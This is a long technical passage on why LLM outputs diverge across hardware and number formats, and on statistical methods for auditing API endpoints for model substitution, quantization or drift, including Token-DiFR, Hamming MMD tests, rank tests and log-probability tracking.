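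Averaging the index over many prompts leaves out identical outputs, which have no index. Suppose that out of ten pairs, two split at tokens 50 and 150 and the other eight match for all 500 tokens. The average index is 100, which makes the environments look unstable. It is fairer to divide the number of splits by the number of tokens compared, which gives 2 in 4,200, or one split per 2,100 tokens. This rate estimates the per-token probability $p$ in the earlier formula for long outputs. If the index marks the earliest split among any of the environments, it also falls as a tester adds more of them.

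The index shows where the texts first differed, but it is not evidence that a numerical error grew gradually up to that point. Verma gives this caveat for a test of two attention programs, whose outputs typically first differed around character 224.

Up to the split, both environments have processed the same text, so their probabilities are directly comparable. Yuan and colleagues take the top token's probability at each matching position, calculate its standard deviation across environments, and average over the positions. In the example, the standard deviations are 0.007, 0.014 and 0, which average 0.007, or 0.7 percentage points.

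Pape and colleagues use log-probabilities, the logarithms of these probabilities. If the top token at position $t$ has probability $p_t$ in one environment and $q_t$ in the other, the root-mean-square error (RMSE) over $n$ matching tokens is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(\ln p_t - \ln q_t\right)^2}.$$

This comes to 0.016 in the example, meaning that the probabilities typically differ by about 1.6% of their value.

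They also measure the top-5 overlap, which is the Jaccard similarity between the two environments' sets of five most probable tokens. This measure is coarse. It has only six possible values, and a single different token lowers it from 1 to 0.67. It also ignores order, so if "about" and "roughly" merely swap ranks at position 4, the overlap there can be 1 even though the texts split at that token.

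Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the full probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over all tokens $i$:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i P_i \ln\frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

Suppose A gives "about" a probability of 0.46 and "roughly" 0.45, B gives them 0.45 and 0.46, and all other probabilities are equal. The KL divergence is only 0.0002, but greedy decoding picks a different token. At another position, the top token's probability might fall from 0.90 to 0.80 while every other token's probability doubles. The KL divergence is then 0.037, more than 150 times as large, but greedy decoding picks the same token. KL divergence measures how much the probabilities moved, but a change in the greedy choice depends on how close the top two tokens were.

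### Scoring one fixed text

All these measures stop where the outputs split, so they can miss nearly all of a long output. The tester can avoid this by giving both environments the prompt followed by the same fixed text. Each environment then computes next-token probabilities at every position in the text. Neither generates anything, so a disagreement at token 51 has no effect on token 52. A 1,000-token text gives 1,000 comparisons, from which the tester can calculate the average KL divergence and the share of positions where the two environments rank different tokens as most likely.

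Scoring is fast because a model can process every position of a known text in one forward pass. But this pass can add numbers in a different order from token-by-token generation, which introduces some rounding differences. Having a server score its own output gives a baseline for these differences. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that a server running Llama 3.1 8B reproduced about 99% of its own tokens when it scored them with the same random seed. A second environment that also reproduced 99% of them would be no different from the first by this measure.

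Fixed-text scoring does not estimate how often users will get different answers, because by design it excludes the effect of a changed token on the tokens after it. The result also depends on the text. A passage with many near-ties between candidate tokens will show more disagreement than a routine one, so it is usually best to score output from the product under test.

The main obstacle is that many endpoints return log-probabilities for only a few top tokens, only for text they generate themselves, or not at all. If an endpoint returns only the top few, a tester can group all other tokens into one category and calculate a lower bound on the KL divergence. Comparing individual positions also requires both environments to split the text into the same tokens. If they don't, a tester can still compare the total log-probability of the whole text.

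### Twelve configurations and three number formats

Yuan and colleagues used the divergence index to measure how much hardware and batch size affect divergence. They tested two reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, and two ordinary models on five sets of math and programming problems. They ran every model with greedy decoding in vLLM under all 12 combinations of two GPU types (L40S and A100), two GPU counts (two and four) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32).

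They repeated this in three number formats. BF16 and FP16 both store a number in 16 bits, but BF16 uses seven of them for the significant digits and FP16 uses ten. FP32 uses 23 of its 32 bits for the significant digits. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy (in percentage points) and length (in tokens) across the 12 configurations on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition math problems.

| Model | Accuracy, BF16 | Accuracy, FP16 | Accuracy, FP32 | Length, BF16 | Length, FP16 | Length, FP32 |
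|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 | 5,990 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 | 7,822 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 | 48 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 | 50 | 0 |

The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored from 36.7% to 53.3% on AIME in BF16 across the six A100 configurations alone, although the weights, prompts and decoding method were the same. This is a difference of five problems, since each AIME problem counts for 3.3 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the standard deviation of the model's BF16 scores was only 1.04 points.

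The text varied far more than these MATH500 scores suggest. In BF16, the 12 outputs were not all identical on 99.6% of the MATH500 problems, and the average divergence index was 65. In FP16, outputs diverged on 86% of the problems, at token 395 on average. In FP32, they diverged on 5.8%, at token 1,826. (The paper's main text gives 2.2% for FP32, but the ranking of the formats is the same.)

Reasoning models are more likely to diverge partly because they write more. Yuan and colleagues let them generate up to 32,768 tokens, compared with 2,048 for ordinary models, which gave them many more chances to diverge. They also found that the reasoning models' top two tokens often had very similar probabilities.

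However, the ordinary models did not diverge much later than the reasoning models. In BF16, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct diverged on every AIME problem, at token 82 on average, compared with 46 and 67 for the reasoning models. The biggest difference was how much text followed the divergence. The ordinary models' accuracy could also vary less, even when their text changed, because they failed most of the problems. In a separate test with random sampling, they solved only about 11% and 5%.

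### Near-ties

In an example from Yuan and colleagues, two BF16 runs of the same question diverged at the choice between "know" and "have". In the first run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the second, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the run continued with "have".

The first run's lead of almost six percentage points is a small difference in logits. The gap between two tokens' logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. This gap was 0.125 in the first run and almost exactly zero in the second. Neighboring BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are also 0.125 apart, so if the logits were in that range, rounding one of them to the next available value would account for the whole change.

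Other experiments have found that outputs diverge at much narrower gaps between the top two tokens. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran models in BF16 and FP16 on identical hardware. Repeated runs in the same format were bit-identical, but the two formats produced different text on 49% to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and task. With the small model TinyLlama, outputs diverged on 59 of 100 math problems. At the point of divergence, the median gap between the top two logits was about 0.00001, and on 30 of the 59 problems the two were exactly equal. On comparable problems where the outputs agreed, the median gap was about 5.9. The error accumulated in earlier layers was no larger in the outputs that diverged, so divergence depended on how close the top two tokens were.

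The speculative decoding test gave a similar result. Van den Bosch found that every divergence from ordinary greedy output occurred where the top two logits differed by at most 0.023, while the median gap was 3.0.

Felicio derived how often tokens should flip. If each logit has a small, independent random error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the share of tokens that flip is approximately

$$\frac{\rho(0)\,\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}},$$

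where $\rho(0)$ is the density of positions at which the gap between the top two logits is close to zero. Halving the errors should therefore halve the number of flips. Felicio's subject was compressed models, but Yuan and colleagues' results fit the same rule. On a given type of GPU, the top token's probability varied about six to nine times as much in BF16 as in FP16. For the two reasoning models, the average divergence index was 5 to 10 times as high in FP16.

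The size of the numerical error alone can't predict how much the text will change. Under the formula, two models with equally large errors will diverge at different rates if one has more near-ties. The type of error also matters. Felicio found that random noise in the logits caused a median of 14% more flips than real compression methods did at the same KL divergence.

A flipped token may also leave the answer unchanged, as in Yuan and colleagues' example of "the" becoming "that". When Du and colleagues had Qwen2.5-3B write programs in both formats, only 26.2% of the outputs were identical, but 97.6% had the same test results. Correctness changed more often in math, where the same model was right in one format and wrong in the other on 19% of GSM8K problems.

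### Reducing the error

FP32 removes most of the variation, but Yuan and colleagues report that it takes about twice the memory and time of BF16. Their alternative, LayerCast, stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 one layer at a time, just before each layer's matrix multiplication. All the arithmetic is done in FP32, but the full set of weights is never in memory at that size. LayerCast uses 34% less memory than ordinary FP32. It should save less time than memory, since the calculations are no shorter.

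Yuan and colleagues tested LayerCast with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the six A100 configurations. With LayerCast, the model scored 43.3% on AIME'24 in all six, the same as with FP32. BF16 averaged 45.6%, so LayerCast made the score more stable but not higher. On the easy programming problems, scores ranged from 73.1% to 74.2% with LayerCast and from 69.8% to 74.2% with BF16.

Higher precision reduces rounding errors, but the order of the additions can still vary. Even in FP32, the two reasoning models' outputs diverged on 24% and 30% of the hardest programming problems, usually after thousands of tokens. Batch-invariant kernels keep the order the same across batch sizes but don't reduce rounding errors. They can make outputs identical on one type of hardware with one software version, but a different GPU may still add the numbers in another order.

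Du and colleagues tried a repair that needs less computation. It recalculates only the last step, which produces the logits, in FP32 when the top two logits are less than 0.001 apart. This happened on roughly 1% of tokens. The method raised the share of prompts with identical BF16 and FP16 output by 22 to 36 percentage points on one type of GPU and by 12 to 21 points on two others, and it made generation less than 4% slower. Using FP32 for some of the earlier layers as well reduced agreement, from 63% to 44% in one test. The benefit also disappeared at batch sizes of eight or more, so the method is of little use on a busy commercial server. It has not been compared directly with LayerCast.

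### Variation above temperature 0

Greedy decoding hides any change in probability that does not alter which token ranks first. Fu, Martínez and colleagues measured the probabilities themselves in *Beyond Reproducibility* (January 2026). They tested four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on three Nvidia GPUs and a Huawei chip, using BF16 throughout. They ran each of ten evaluation questions 50 times per configuration, in batches with 1, 3, 7 or 15 other questions. At every position before the outputs diverged, they recorded the standard deviation and range of the ten highest token probabilities. The standard deviation is easier to compare between studies because the range tends to widen as runs are added.

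About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01% over the 50 runs, and about 1% varied by as much as 5%. The 0.01% figure is somewhat misleading, since most of the ten tokens at any position have a probability close to zero. Variation was largest for probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible near 0 and 1. The pattern was similar for all four models and all four chips, and for versions of Gemma 3 with 270 million to 12 billion parameters.

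The formula that turns logits into probabilities explains this. Fu and colleagues found that the logits varied by about the same amount whatever the token's probability. If one token's logit changes by a small amount $\delta$ and the others stay the same, its probability $p$ changes by about

$$p(1-p)\,\delta.$$

For a change of 0.1, this is 2.5 percentage points at a probability of 0.5, but only 0.1 points at 0.99.

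Greedy decoding (temperature 0) still picks the top token if its probability falls from 70% to 68%, but the same drop can change the output when the software samples at temperature 1. Even with a fixed seed, about 2% of the possible random draws would produce a different token than before the drop.

Fu and colleagues suggest that this variation could also affect text quality, but they measured only probabilities. If rounding raises a token's probability about as often as it lowers it, the effects should largely average out over many runs. Yuan and colleagues have some evidence of this from sampling at temperature 0.7. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in BF16, the standard deviation of AIME accuracy across six configurations was 1.7 points when they averaged 16 runs per problem and 0.4 points when they averaged 64. With 64 runs in FP32, it was 0.7 points. They attribute the higher figure in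 FP32 than in BF16 to the small number of problems.

Fu and colleagues found that probabilities varied more in larger batches, while Yuan and colleagues found slightly less variation. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the studies changed different things. Fu and colleagues compared repeated runs in a shared batch on fixed hardware, whereas Yuan and colleagues compared GPU types and counts while holding the batch size fixed.

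Fu and colleagues also propose estimating a model's sensitivity from the probabilities in a single run, by looking for positions where several tokens are plausible. This would take much less compute than 50 runs, but the tester would have to set the threshold to match the likely numerical error. A tester who had seen only the first run and searched for gaps of one or two percentage points would have missed the "know" and "have" example.

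### Checking a provider with a shared seed

When an endpoint returns no log-probabilities, a tester who has the model's weights can still check the text it returns. Karvonen and colleagues' method for this, Token-DiFR, uses the random seed to compute which token the provider should have chosen at each position.

It relies on a sampling method called Gumbel-Max, which vLLM and most other modern engines use. The software draws a random number $g_i$ for every token $i$, multiplies it by the temperature $T$, adds it to the token's logit $z_i$, and picks the token with the highest total:

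$$\arg\max_i\,(z_i + T g_i)$$

If the provider and the verifier use the same seed, they draw the same random numbers, so only differences in the logits can make them sample different tokens.

The verifier feeds the prompt and the provider's text to a trusted copy of the model in one forward pass, as in fixed-text scoring. At each position, it adds the random numbers to the logits and finds the highest total. The score is that total minus the total for the provider's token. Suppose two tokens have logits of 2 and 1, the temperature is 1, and the random numbers are 0.3 and 1.2. The totals are 2.3 and 2.2, so the provider should have returned the first token. If it returned the second, the score is 0.1, which rounding might explain. If both random numbers had been 0.3, the score for the second token would be 1, which would be much harder to attribute to rounding. The verifier caps extreme scores,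 averages over many tokens, and compares the result with scores from configurations known to be correct.

A single token is weak evidence of a fault, because a faulty configuration usually produces the correct token. For Llama 3.1 8B, correct configurations matched the verifier on about 99% of tokens, a version with 4-bit weights on 92%, and a server with the wrong seed on 76%. Karvonen and colleagues therefore report detection accuracy for batches of different sizes. Their measure is the AUC, the probability that a faulty batch of tokens scores worse than a correct one. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, their most difficult model, the AUC for 4-bit weights was above 0.999 with 300 tokens. Compressing the model's stored record of earlier tokens to 8 bits was harder to detect, and the AUC reached 0.998 with about 3,000 tokens. For a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, the AUC was only 0.77 with 10,000 tokens,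 although other ways of combining the scores did better on small deviations.

The range of hardware that the verifier accepts as correct also affects the result. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the Hugging Face engine differed from vLLM about as much as the 8-bit compression did, even though both engines ran the same weights at the same precision. Treating that difference as normal would have hidden the compression, so Karvonen and colleagues excluded the Hugging Face runs from the main comparison. No statistical rule can determine which differences to treat as normal, because that depends on how much variation the customer will accept.

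A simpler check uses cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability that the trusted model gives the provider's tokens. It needs no seed, but for faults such as quantization it needs about 5 to 10 times as much text as Token-DiFR. A dishonest provider can also defeat it by lowering the temperature slightly, which offsets the rise in cross-entropy that compression tends to cause. In the tests, this reduced detection by cross-entropy almost to chance, while Token-DiFR still worked.

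At temperature 0, the verifier needs no seed and only has to check whether each token was the model's top choice. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues ran this check on five public endpoints for Llama 3.1 8B, sending 2,000 prompts to each. Groq's scores were close to those of an uncompressed model, and SiliconFlow's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older prompt template and system prompt, which probably explains much of their difference. A high score therefore shows that an endpoint departs from the chosen reference, but the tester still has to find out whether the cause is compression or a harmless difference, such as the template.

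A provider could also pass this check by running the full model only for requests at temperature 0. Verifying ordinary sampled output requires the provider to accept a seed and disclose how it samples. Karvonen and colleagues had not tested their verification method with speculative decoding. The method also requires the model's weights, so customers cannot use it on closed models such as Claude or GPT.

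## Testing whether an endpoint's outputs differ or have changed

A tester who shares no seed with the provider can still collect many outputs from each of two endpoints and test whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. The same test can detect drift when applied to outputs collected from one endpoint on two dates.

### Excess disagreement

Suppose two endpoints each answer a question with X 90% of the time and Y 10% of the time. Two runs on the same endpoint disagree 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time, and so do two runs on different endpoints. A tester who measured only the match rate between endpoints would get 82% and might conclude that the providers differ, although they behave identically.

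Excess disagreement removes this baseline. It is the disagreement between two environments, $D_{AB}$, minus the average disagreement within each:

$$E = D_{AB} - \frac{D_{AA} + D_{BB}}{2}$$

| A's answers (X/Y) | B's answers (X/Y) | Within A | Within B | Between A and B | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | 90/10 | 18% | 18% | 18% | 0 |
| 90/10 | 70/30 | 18% | 42% | 34% | 4 points |
| 70/30 | 70/30 | 42% | 42% | 42% | 0 |

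The identical endpoints in the last row disagree more often than the different ones in the second, so a raw match rate would wrongly rank the identical pair as less similar. If each environment always repeats its own answer, disagreement within each is zero, and the excess over a set of prompts equals the rate at which the two environments disagree.

Excess disagreement is closely related to the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a standard measure of the distance between two distributions. MMD starts from a kernel, a function that scores how similar two outputs are. Its square is the average similarity within A, plus the average similarity within B, minus twice the average similarity between them. An exact-match kernel scores identical outputs 1 and all others 0, so the average similarity is the match rate, or 1 minus the disagreement. This gives

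$$\text{MMD}^2 = (1-D_{AA}) + (1-D_{BB}) - 2(1-D_{AB}) = 2E.$$

For the 90/10 and 70/30 endpoints, it is 0.82 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.66 = 0.08, twice the excess of 0.04. Summing the squared differences between the endpoints' answer probabilities also gives 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08.

Squaring makes small differences almost disappear. If B answered X 88% of the time instead of 70%, the excess would be only 0.04 points, so the excess doesn't show how many customers would be affected. The total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, is a better measure of that. It equals the smallest share of B's answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match. The distance is 20 points for the 70/30 endpoint and 2 points for the 88/12 one.

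### Kernels for longer texts

The exact-match kernel is of little use for long sampled outputs. Ten 50-token completions from each endpoint may contain no duplicates, in which case every match rate and the estimated excess are zero, whether or not the endpoints differ.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared kernels that count partial matches between outputs. The Hamming kernel, which counts the positions at which two outputs have the same token, performed best. If each word is a token, "The limit is about five tons" and "The limit is roughly five tons" match at five of six positions. "The limit is just about five tons" matches the first sentence only at the first three positions, because the extra word shifts everything after it.

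With the Hamming kernel, MMD compares how often each token appears at each position and ignores how the tokens combine. Suppose one endpoint returns "yes yes" half the time and "no no" half the time, while another returns "yes no" and "no yes" equally often. For both endpoints, each word appears half the time at each position, so the MMD is zero even though the endpoints never return the same text. A kernel that counts all shared substrings would eventually detect any difference, but it was so slow that Gao and colleagues had to run fewer simulations.

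### The permutation test

An estimated excess above zero can be due to chance. Suppose ten runs on A give X nine times and Y once, and ten runs on B give X seven times and Y three times. The estimated excess is 0.7 percentage points. A permutation test checks how easily chance could produce an excess this large. It pools all 20 outputs, repeatedly divides them at random into two groups of ten, and recalculates the excess each time. If the endpoints were identical, the original grouping would be no more likely than the random ones to give a large excess.

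The p-value is the share of random groupings with an excess at least as large as the observed one. Here it is 0.58, because the four Ys split three to one or more unevenly in 58% of groupings. Ten runs per endpoint are therefore far too few to detect this difference on one prompt. With 100 runs per endpoint and the same proportions, the p-value would be below 0.001.

When a test uses several prompts, the tester shuffles outputs only within each prompt and adds up or averages the results across prompts. The test assumes that, if nothing differs, any output could equally well have come from either group. Sending all of A's requests in the morning and all of B's in the evening can break this assumption, because a difference in server load would look like a difference between endpoints.

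### Llama endpoints in 2024

The power of a test is the chance that it detects a difference that exists. Gao and colleagues measured it by comparing models with altered versions of themselves. They asked each model to continue 25 short Wikipedia passages in five languages, at temperature 1 and with up to 50 tokens per completion. With an average of ten samples per prompt and a 5% false-positive rate, the Hamming test had a median power of 77.4%.

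The results behind that median vary widely, and some appear below. The watermark in the last column is a hidden statistical pattern that lets a provider recognize its own model's text.

| Model | Power, 4-bit version | Power, 8-bit version | Power, watermarked version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 93% | 79% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 8% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 100% | 54% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12% | 6% | 43% |

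The test detected the 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B hardly more often than it raised a false alarm. It did best when one model replaced another. Even in the harder task of comparing characters instead of tokens, it detected these swaps in every trial, except for swaps within the Llama family, where it detected the closest pairs about 75% of the time.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints from nine providers that offered four Llama models. To allow for harmless differences in precision, they counted an endpoint as different only if its outputs differed from those of both the full-precision and the 16-bit reference weights. Eleven endpoints differed, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon Bedrock's. All of Azure's, Deepinfra's and Together's endpoints passed. The paper discloses that Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together. Each test cost less than a dollar.

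Some of the differences were large. The outputs of Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as Llama 3 8B's outputs differ from GPT-3.5 Turbo's. But the test could not identify the cause. Perplexity's completions were less varied than the reference model's, which might be because of a different sampling setting, a different model or something else.

A rejection does not show that the outputs are worse. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the distance between two endpoints accounted for only 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. Some pairs were far apart because they failed the same problems in different ways. With enough samples, the test will reject for differences too small for any user to notice, so the estimated distance is worth reporting alongside the p-value.

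The test result can also depend on the prompts. Fireworks' Llama 3.1 8B passed on the Wikipedia passages but failed on the programming and chat prompts. A tester who had used only the Wikipedia passages would have missed the difference, so a customer should test with prompts like the ones the product will send.

Later work has applied similar tests to other kinds of endpoints. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the Hamming test on unofficial resellers of closed models. Only the developers have those models' weights, so the official endpoint served as the reference. One reseller's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 outputs differed from the official ones on both math and science questions. The paper warns that passing the test does not prove that a configuration is served faithfully. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents by offering a model several equivalent tools, such as three email services,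 and recording how often it chooses each. Its statistic is the squared distance between two sets of choice frequencies, essentially the exact-match MMD applied to tools.

### Ranking each response

The Hamming test needs several responses from the endpoint to each prompt. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one. For each prompt, the tester requests one response from the endpoint and generates 100 with a trusted local copy of the model. The local model then scores all 101. At each position in a response, it ranks every token in its vocabulary by probability, and the response's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks. A response made up entirely of the model's top choices scores 0, and less likely tokens raise the score.

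The tester then calculates the share of local responses that score lower than the endpoint's response, breaking ties at random. If the endpoint's response scores higher than 37 of the 100, its rank is 0.37. If the endpoint runs the same model with the same settings, every rank from 0 to 1 is equally likely. A model that chooses unlikely tokens more often will have too many ranks near 1. The Cramér–von Mises test measures the departure from an even spread over $n$ prompts:

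$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(r_{(i)} - e_i\right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}, \qquad e_i = \frac{i - 0.5}{n}$$

Here $r_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest rank, and $e_i$ is the value it would have if the ranks were perfectly evenly spaced.

With a budget of 100 requests, this method can cover 100 prompts, whereas Zhu and colleagues' version of the Hamming test sent ten prompts ten times each. The prompts can be ordinary user questions asked once, so a dishonest provider will find it harder to recognize the test and switch to the genuine model. The tester's own hardware has to do most of the work, generating 10,000 responses.

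Zhu and colleagues simulated providers that sent anywhere from none to all of their requests to an altered model, and averaged each test's statistical power over that range. When the altered model was a 4-bit version of the original, the rank test averaged 0.39 on Gemma 2 9B, 0.64 on Llama 3.2 3B and 0.59 on Mistral 7B. The Hamming test averaged 0.21, 0.63 and 0.50 on the same models. Neither test reliably detected 8-bit versions, for which the highest average was 0.16.

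The two tests gave mostly the same results on live endpoints. Both found clear differences for Llama 3.2 3B at the providers Nebius and Novita. But on Hugging Face's endpoint for Mistral 7B, the Hamming test rejected every time and the rank test only 19% of the time. The endpoint left out the space at the start of each response, which shifted every later character by one position, as an extra word does in the tons example. When Zhu and colleagues put the space back, the Hamming test's rejection rate fell to 21%.

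The rank test can also miss changes, because two different responses can have the same average log-rank. An endpoint's wording or even its answers could change while the distribution of scores stays the same. Like the seed check devised by Karvonen and colleagues, the rank test requires the model's weights.

### Allowing for legitimate settings

Both tests compare an endpoint with one reference configuration, but honest providers may configure the same model differently. They may set a default system prompt, limit the choice of tokens, or penalize words the model has already used. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines an honest endpoint as one that runs the advertised model under any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. It sets each test's threshold high enough that none of these configurations would cause too many false alarms. At those thresholds, with 200 requests, its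 adapted versions of the Hamming and rank tests had no power to detect a provider that sent 10% of requests to another model.

Their alternative relies on the fact that a changed setting usually shifts all responses slightly, while a substitute model adds a few very unusual ones. A trusted copy of the model computes the surprisal $s_t$ of each token in a response, which is the negative logarithm of its probability. The score is

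$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}},$$

where $H_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are the mean and variance of the surprisal the model would expect at that position. The method first finds the temperature at which the scores of the whole batch center on zero, which absorbs most differences in settings. It then counts the responses that still score above 3 and flags the endpoint if there are too many. In the tests, the limit was between five and eight out of 200.

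Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 live endpoints for Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B that they classified as honest. No endpoint had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. They also simulated providers that sent 10% of requests to a substitute. In 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and request type, 200 requests were enough to detect the substitution at least 69% of the time. The method failed most clearly when the substitute was the previous release of Qwen, served from its developer's own platform. On long responses, it detected this substitute at most 7% of the time, even when the substitute answered a quarter of the requests. Endpoints with 4-bit weights also passed nearly every time on short responses.

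API-TAIL is designed to detect fewer kinds of change than the Hamming test. Changing the temperature or adding a repetition penalty will alter the text, but API-TAIL counts much of that difference as normal. It is suited to catching a provider that bills for one model and serves another. A customer who wants to detect output changes from any cause needs a test with a stricter reference.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

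To test for drift, the tester compares an endpoint's current outputs with its earlier ones. The best-known comparison over time is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at temperature 0.1. GPT-4's accuracy at deciding whether a number is prime fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

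The first version of the study used only 500 primes, so "yes" was always the right answer. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, GPT-4 got 97.6% of them right in March and 2.4% in June. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that this test cannot distinguish the ability to recognize primes from a habit of answering "prime". They tested 500 composite numbers and found that GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" in March and "composite" in June. In their view, both versions of both models were equally bad at the task.

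Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers in a revised version of October 2023, which is where the fall from 84% to 51% comes from. Their published counts give these results for GPT-4:

| Version | Primes right | Composites right | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
| June | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |

The June version answered "composite" 98.7% of the time, so its 51% score reflects a default answer, as the critics said. The March version partly distinguished primes from composites, but the task may have been easy. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random from 1,000 to 20,000, and about two-thirds of the composites in that range end in 5 or an even digit. A rule that called those numbers composite and all others prime would score about 84%, the same as GPT-4 in March. Narayanan and Kapoor had ruled out this shortcut by using only composites with no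 factor below 30. The 84% score is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 could test whether a number is prime.

GPT-4's behavior did change. The prompt told it to think step by step, but its average response shrank from 638 characters in March to four in June. Without that instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, a gap of about 9 points, compared with 33 when the instruction was included. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a change in behavior can break a product even if the model has lost no ability.

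The study's programming test shows the same distinction. Between March and June, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without edits fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. After Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, 70% of the June programs passed the tests, compared with 52% in March.

For one task, a survey of 1,506 opinion questions, they also measured how often two runs of the same version disagreed. Between March and June, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed. Two runs of the March version disagreed on 2.8% of questions and two runs of the June version on 7.0%, an average of 4.9%. The change between versions was therefore about 22 percentage points more than random variation would explain.

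### Tracking log-probabilities

Chen and colleagues compared two versions that OpenAI had labeled as different. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes detecting model substitution from the case where a model's behavior shifts from month to month even though the provider considers the model unchanged. Such a shift can happen at any time, so tests for it have to be frequent and therefore cheap.

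Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send an endpoint the single letter "x" and request one token of output with its log-probabilities. The endpoint returns these for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. They vary slightly between requests because of the batch effects described earlier, so the method averages each token's log-probability over several requests. The statistic is the average absolute difference between the old and new means:

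$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\bar a_i^{\,\text{old}} - \bar a_i^{\,\text{new}}\right|$$

Here $m$ is the number of different tokens returned. If only two tokens appeared and their mean log-probabilities moved from −0.10 to −0.12 and from −2.50 to −2.44, $S$ would be 0.04. When a token is missing from one response, the method assigns it the lowest log-probability in that response. A permutation test then gives the p-value.

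Chauvin and colleagues tested log-probability tracking on 290 altered versions of five small open models. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one conversation. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which changes the weights far less, was harder to detect. Over all the alterations, log-probability tracking had a detection accuracy (AUC) of 0.92, compared with 0.67 for the Hamming test and 0.88 for a test based on accuracy on 100 algebra questions. The confidence intervals for 0.92 and 0.88 overlap, so its clearest advantage over the algebra test is cost. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 a year for log-probability tracking, $146 for the Hamming test and $332 for the algebra questions. The $0.14 pays for one request an hour, so collecting ten new samples takes ten hours.

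Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 live endpoints from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or about 0.9 changes per endpoint per year. All but three of the suspected changes involved open-weight models, whose users might expect the weights to stay fixed. None of the providers the researchers contacted confirmed a change. Two said they could not share details, although one, Nebius, added that it makes changes regularly.

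The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware. One suspected change on the provider Chutes left the probabilities the same and changed only the tokens attached to them, probably because the tokenizer changed slightly. The first token could also stay the same while later ones change, for example if a provider made responses shorter. The biggest obstacle is that only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter returned log-probabilities.

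### Watching prompts with near-ties

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes in endpoints that return only text. It uses border inputs, which are prompts whose two most likely first tokens are almost equally probable. Even at temperature 0, the endpoint may return one token about half the time and the other the rest of the time. A tiny change to the weights can break the near-tie, after which the endpoint always returns the same token. The same change wouldn't alter the output for an ordinary prompt, because its most likely token is too far ahead of the second.

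The tester finds border inputs by sending many one-token prompts three times each and keeping those that return more than one answer. The tester then samples each of five border inputs 50 times as a reference and three times at every later check. The test statistic is the total variation distance between the old and new answers, averaged over the five inputs. If an input used to return two tokens equally often and now returns only one of them, its distance is 0.5.

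In tests on nine altered open models, the method detected a single fine-tuning step with an AUC of 0.87. Its overall AUC was 0.90, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The best text-only alternative, a version of the Hamming test at temperature 0, reached 0.88 and cost $67 a year.

With only three samples per check, a prompt that is still evenly split between two tokens will return the same token all three times in a quarter of checks, which looks exactly like a broken tie. On live endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues therefore counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four. They monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight changes. Together's public changelog confirmed one of them, a redirect of requests for Mistral 7B to a different model, Ministral 3 14B.

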